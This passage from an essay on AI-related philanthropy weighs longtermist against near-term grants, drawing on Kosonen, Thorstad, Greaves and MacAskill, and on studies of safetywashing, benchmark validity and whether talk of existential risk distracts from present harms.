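Discounting tiny probabilities can also prevent people from cooperating. Kosonen gives an example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and many separate defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are a million systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance, and each costs $100 to use. Using them all would cost $100 million and give a 63 per cent chance of saving everyone. But if each operator ignores probabilities below one in 10,000, nobody spends the $100 and the asteroid hits.

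The operators could avoid this by asking what they can achieve together. But almost any long shot belongs to some group of projects that is likely to succeed at something. A funder can reasonably ask for a group that shares a specific aim, with evidence that its combined chance of success is substantial. A million asteroid defences would meet both conditions. Grouping projects only because they might somehow improve the future would bring back the vague pools that Yudkowsky complained about.

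Kosonen argues that discounting tiny probabilities doesn't defeat longtermism. A funder who accepts this still has to show that her own grant adds something to the joint effort.

### Choices open to the funder

She could act on her best estimate. If she makes many independent grants, her mistakes will partly cancel, and she won't reject a good project just because its value is uncertain. But she risks treating a guess of 51 per cent as a measurement. DiGiovanni says that people who rely on best guesses should try to include even speculative considerations. She could also check whether the project still looks good if the possible harm is 10 per cent larger than she thought, which it wouldn't at 51/49.

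Another approach is to prefer effects that look good under many assumptions. Karnofsky suggests farm animal welfare or global poverty for people who want a small but robustly positive impact. Within AI safety, she could look for projects that reduce both the risk of an AI takeover and the risk that a few people use AI to seize power. Such projects would still be useful if she were wrong about which danger is greater. But this approach could lead her to reject the most valuable projects, and the argument over sabotage shows that a project may seem robust only because nobody has thought of the objection yet.

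She could pay for information first. Suppose a project will do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, at odds of 51/49, so its expected value is 2 units. A preliminary study would predict the direction correctly 70 per cent of the time. If she funds the project only after a favourable result, the expected value rises to 21 units, so the study is worth up to 19. If the study were right only 51 per cent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because even an unfavourable result would leave good and harm equally likely, giving her no reason to change her decision. Studies are therefore most useful for near-term steps that somebody can test, such as how companies respond to a new safety tool, because no study she could buy would reveal how the next million years will go.

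Finally, she could save the money until she knows more. This makes sense if better evidence is likely to arrive soon and the opportunity will still exist. It makes less sense for a bill that comes to a vote next month, or if AI companies will make the important decisions before she has learned anything.

Karnofsky doubts that keeping options open works in public policy. A foundation that saves its money can decide later how to spend it, but a campaigner who persuades a legislature to give officials a new power usually has no say in how they use it. For example, a law might let an agency halt the training of dangerous models without requiring it to do so. One government could use that power to prevent a catastrophe, and the next could use it against companies that support its opponents. A funder should estimate how likely each use is before counting the law as a way to keep options open.

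## Deciding whether to pursue work that has no long-run effect

An effort that fails all the checks can still do some good. The liability study and California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone might be examples. If the funder concludes that the study's expected long-run effect is too small to influence her choice, or sets that effect aside because she can't predict it, she still has to decide whether the near-term benefits justify the grant.

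### Better uses for the same resources

The opportunity cost of an effort is the value of the best alternative use of its resources. A funder who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety spending gives up a great deal by paying for the liability study instead. A funder who rejects longtermism still faces an opportunity cost, because $1 million spent on malaria nets would save about 250 lives, and the study would have to help many injured workers to match that.

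Skilled people and political attention are scarce too. A lawyer who understands machine learning can spend the next two years on factory machines or on audit rules for frontier developers, but not both. A legislature might have time for only one hearing on AI in a session. If that hearing is on dismissal software, its members may feel they have dealt with AI and move on.

### False reassurance

Work on a small danger can make people think somebody has taken care of a large one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines a version of this problem in AI research, where companies and researchers can present capability improvements as progress on safety.

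"Safetywashing" combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, standard tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score per model. It then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. For MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, the correlation was 0.79. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only about 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench was hardly distinct from them. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability like this. Others did not, and more capable models were more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful for building weapons.

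If a safety property improves whenever a company trains a bigger model, a grant to improve it may add little, because the company would have improved it anyway. Ren and colleagues also observe that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants, which resembles Yudkowsky's bait and switch. But a property that correlates highly with capabilities can still be valuable to the people who use the model, and a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

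A later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and also found problems with the labels. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ-accuracy as their only bias result, so a company could appear to have reduced bias when it had mainly improved reasoning.

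Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). Here π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69 without reading any records, higher than five of the 21 real models. Another test, AgentHarm, gives models better safety scores for completing less of a harmful task. The best score among the 18 models compared went to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that may have been too weak to finish some of the tasks. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once and call their analysis exploratory, but the program's score of 0.69 follows directly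 from the formula.

Some safety work adds something that larger models alone would not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvements in capability would predict. Testing in a particular setting can also help, because safety depends on a system's users and context as well as on the system itself, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out. A city that checks its benefits software against its own residents' claims may learn things that no general benchmark would reveal. But if the city then announced that it had made AI safe, it would be giving false reassurance.

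### Reasons that don't depend on the far future

Suppose the city's software wrongly flags 300 families a year for benefit fraud, and a $50,000 review would cut that to 100. In the first year, the review would keep 200 families from wrongly losing income, at a cost of $250 per family. Those families would benefit even though no frontier developer would change anything as a result.

The city may also owe the review to the people whose claims the software handles. If the software makes twice as many mistakes with one ethnic group's claims, members of that group have a complaint about how their government treats them. That complaint would be just as valid if humanity had only fifty years left. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a worry about "deferred justice", in which attention to speculative future risks keeps postponing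 fair treatment for people AI already harms.

Other duties come from relationships and roles. An employer has an obligation to a worker injured by its machine that a stranger doesn't have. A city's benefits officer has agreed to handle claims fairly, and residents rely on her to do it. If she set claims aside to read about superintelligence, she would be failing at her job even if the reading did some good.

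A longtermist could reply that preventing a catastrophe is important enough to override such duties. Thorstad notes that many arguments for acting on longtermism depend on a claim like this, and that the claim becomes weaker as the expected long-run benefits shrink. There may also be several ways to fulfil a duty. If the city could stop the wrongful flags for $10,000 by switching off one feature, it shouldn't spend $50,000 on the review. A private foundation that has promised the legal scholar nothing doesn't owe her a grant just because someone else has a duty to injured workers.

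In many cases the resources can't go to long-run work. A city council has no power over frontier developers, and it usually can't send local taxes to a research institute. Its alternatives to the review are things like road repairs and library hours, so comparing the review with alignment research doesn't help it decide. The same is true of a foundation whose founder restricted it to occupational health.

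But people often overstate how fixed their resources are. The council's budget may be tied to the city, but its members can still spend an afternoon lobbying the state. The legal scholar can't become a mathematician next month, but she could choose a different subject for her next study. A funder with unrestricted money can't argue that its resources are fixed.

### How often the long run decides a choice

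Thorstad argues that longtermism holds for far fewer decisions than its supporters believe. He gives three reasons to think that the best option rarely has long-run expected benefits that are both close to the best available and larger than the short-term effects of any option.

One of Thorstad's arguments is that large lasting effects are improbable. Suppose an action's possible long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to ten lives saved. The chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and astronomical effects are so unlikely that they add almost nothing to the expected value. Thorstad doesn't claim that every action fits this curve, but he thinks the historical record supports something like it. Economists have found a few effects that may have lasted for centuries, such as the slave trade's damage to trust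 in parts of Africa. Other researchers dispute many of these findings, and most of the events behind them mattered about as much in the short term.

He also argues that possible benefits and harms largely cancel when we can't forecast well. (He calls this "washing out", a different use of the term from Tarsney's.) He illustrates it with a model from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Before seeing any forecast, we expect an action's long-run value to be about zero, give or take some typical amount. If a forecast's typical error is k times that amount, we should multiply the forecast by:

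D = 1 / (1 + k²)

When k is 3, a forecast of 1,000 lives saved counts as only 100. Greaves and MacAskill claim that AI safety spending does 4,000 times as much good as bednets, and k would have to be about 63 for the two to come out equal. Someone who starts out thinking that hardly any grant changes the far future will find that value reasonable, though it may sound extreme. Under this model, the disagreement is therefore about how large an effect we should think possible before we look at the evidence.

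Finally, people can choose only among options they know about. Thorstad imagines a donor with $5,000 who wants to prevent childhood blindness. There may be seventeen children whose treatment on particular days would put the whole world on a better course, but she has no way of knowing who they are. Her actual options are half a dozen charities, and she should probably choose among them by their near-term benefits.

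Thorstad accepts that NASA's asteroid survey may be an exception. Its benefit, humanity's continued existence, could last a very long time. Astronomers can predict asteroids' paths well, and Congress knew of an affordable way to look for them. He doubts that work on AI risk has these advantages. If the overall danger is high, another catastrophe may soon follow the one we prevent, and if it is low, the catastrophe will be hard to find and prevent. He also mentions that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, put at least $30 million into OpenAI to make the industry safer. They later lost their seats on its board, and the money may have helped build dangerous systems.

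A longtermist can answer that one good option is enough. If a donor can give to asteroid detection, it doesn't matter to her how many other uses of her money have no long-run effect. The same reasoning could apply to someone buying breakfast, who could choose a cheaper cereal and donate what she saves. Thorstad responds that preventing catastrophe may not be enough better than the alternatives to govern choices like this. Greaves and MacAskill say that people who don't know of a good option can fund research to find one. Studies of past wars and trade also can't rule out the kind of permanent lock-in that MacAskill thinks advanced AI could cause.

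These replies are strongest for people who have uncommitted money and time to look for other options. They are much weaker for the city council, whose few permitted options may all lack a long-run effect. Both sides can therefore agree that the council should base most of its decisions on near-term value, but they disagree about what the funder should do.

### Preventing catastrophe for people alive today

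If Thorstad is right about the funder too, she should compare near-term benefits. The liability study may still not be the better choice, because preventing an AI catastrophe would also benefit people alive today.

If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, AI safety spending saves one life in expectation for every $12,500, using Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of how much it reduces the risk. Malaria nets save a life for about a third of that. If the funder also counts two later generations of the same size, the cost of AI safety falls to about $4,200 a life, roughly the same as nets. Since Greaves and MacAskill meant their estimate as a cautious minimum, a moderately more optimistic funder could prefer AI safety without giving any weight to the far future.

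Her attitude to risk can change the result. Suppose she has $1 million, which would save 250 lives if she spent it on nets. One AI safety project has a 60 per cent chance of doing as much good as saving 5,000 lives and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm. A more reliable project has a 90 per cent chance of doing as much good as saving 1,250 lives and a 10 per cent chance of doing equal harm. Both have an expected value of 1,000 lives. If she counts harm that she causes twice as heavily as good, the reliable project scores 1,125 − 250, or 875, which is still more than the 250 from nets. The riskier project scores 3,000 − 4,000, or −1,000, so she would rather do nothing than fund it.

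A different kind of caution favours AI safety. Some people care more about whether the world avoids the worst outcomes than about whether their own money does harm. If the funder gives three times the usual weight to any change in the chance of catastrophe, each project is worth 3,000 lives to her. Before she appeals to caution, she needs to know which of these results she wants to avoid.

### Whether the two kinds of work compete

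Critics of work on existential risk often say that it distracts from harms already happening. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Supporters of long-run work could make the opposite complaint, that worrying about biased software leaves people less concerned about catastrophe.

The best evidence on public attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five news items about AI as an existential threat, one read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, one read about AI's benefits, and a control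 group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Reading about existential threats made people more likely to think AI could cause them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read. The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

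In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says we should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. People's answers just after reading five headlines are weak evidence for such a general assumption, partly because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can debate two bills at once.

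Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified the papers and their authors by the keywords in the papers. Among people with at least two papers, 83 per cent of co-authorship links joined authors in the same category. Five or fewer links connected 17 per cent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

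They also report that the links between the fields depend on very few people, with the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lying on 88 per cent of the shortest paths between them. The figure was 86 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the whole network.

Two groups that never write papers together may or may not compete. They may apply to the same foundations, or their skills may be so different that neither could do the other's work. About half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, which gives some reason to doubt that the groups' skills differ that much. But neither the study nor the experiments measure budgets. The funder can tell without a study that the two applications in front of her compete, because she has only one grant left.

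### Skills, reputation and coalitions

People who accept that a project has no direct long-run effect often defend it by pointing to what it might lead to. The liability study could train a scholar who later writes laws governing frontier developers. The city's review could earn its officials a reputation that makes federal policymakers listen to them. A campaign on dismissal software could bring trade unions into a coalition that later supports safety testing. These are all claims about long-run effects, so they have to pass the same checks as any others.

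Suppose a $200,000 programme pays ten researchers to study AI in the workplace, and three of them later move to frontier safety. If two of the three would have moved anyway, the programme has added one researcher to frontier safety. If spending the same money on frontier safety training would have added two, then building skills is a reason to fund that training instead. If five of the ten would have worked on frontier safety without the programme, it has reduced the number of people in that field, since only three moved there. The funder would also need some evidence that researchers do move from one field to the other.

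A reputation can help or hurt. Officials who have run a careful review may be trusted on AI, but only on the kind of software they reviewed. Thorstad says the 2023 dispute over OpenAI's board may have lowered longtermists' status among technology companies. A reputation also fades, so anyone who cites it as a reason to do the work should name a decision it could influence and say when they expect that decision to be made.

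Some evidence supports the argument from coalitions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't led to sustained public action, whereas concern about AI rises when people hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They tested messages on the public and report that the results support this. If they are right, campaigns on those harms could reach people whom warnings of catastrophe don't. But someone angry about losing her job to software may want retraining or a ban on that software, and may have no interest in how companies test frontier models. An advocate who relies on this argument should be able to name the later bill, show that the new allies support it, and explain why they wouldn't have supported it without the earlier campaign. The allies could also insist on using the next bill for their own priorities.

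### Making the decision

The table assumes that the effort has a real near-term benefit and no long-run effect worth counting.

| Assessor's moral view | Can the resources move? | Next-best use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effects matter most | Yes | A project with a credible long-run effect | Fund the other project |
| Long-run effects matter most | Yes | Nothing credible at present | Save the money, or choose by near-term benefit |
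| Long-run effects matter most | No | Other local or restricted projects | Choose by near-term benefit |
| Near-term effects matter most | Yes | A cheaper way to help people, which may include preventing a catastrophe | Fund the other project |
| Near-term effects matter most | Yes or no | Something that helps people less | Pursue the effort |
| A duty requires the result | Yes or no | Another way to fulfil the duty | Choose the better way, and don't drop the duty |

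Whether to fund the legal scholar's study depends mostly on the funder. A funder who has unrestricted money and puts the long run first should decline. If her foundation exists to help injured workers, the study could be an excellent grant. A funder who is unsure whether the long run matters most could divide her budget in advance, so that the study competes with other projects for workers and alignment research competes with other ways of preventing catastrophe. She would still need to justify how much she gave to each side, since money spent on one is unavailable to the other.

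### Describing the work to funders

An applicant whose project has only near-term benefits should describe those benefits and not use catastrophic risk to justify the project. The city could write, "This review will prevent about 200 wrongful fraud flags a year. We don't expect it to affect the risks from more advanced AI." A funder can compare that benefit with other ways to help the same families and check a year later whether the number of wrongful flags fell.

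"AI safety" is too broad a label for the application, because it covers both the review and research on superintelligence. The application should name the harm and the people it affects. If it cites a benchmark, it should state what the score measures, how it is calculated and which models were compared, as Wang and colleagues recommend. It should also say how closely the score tracks general capability, as Ren and colleagues advise for new safety tests.

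If the applicant thinks the project could also build skills or a coalition, she can say so in a separate paragraph with its own evidence. If she wouldn't want the grant for the near-term benefits alone, they are not the real reason for the project, and the funder should judge it by the long-run claim in that paragraph.
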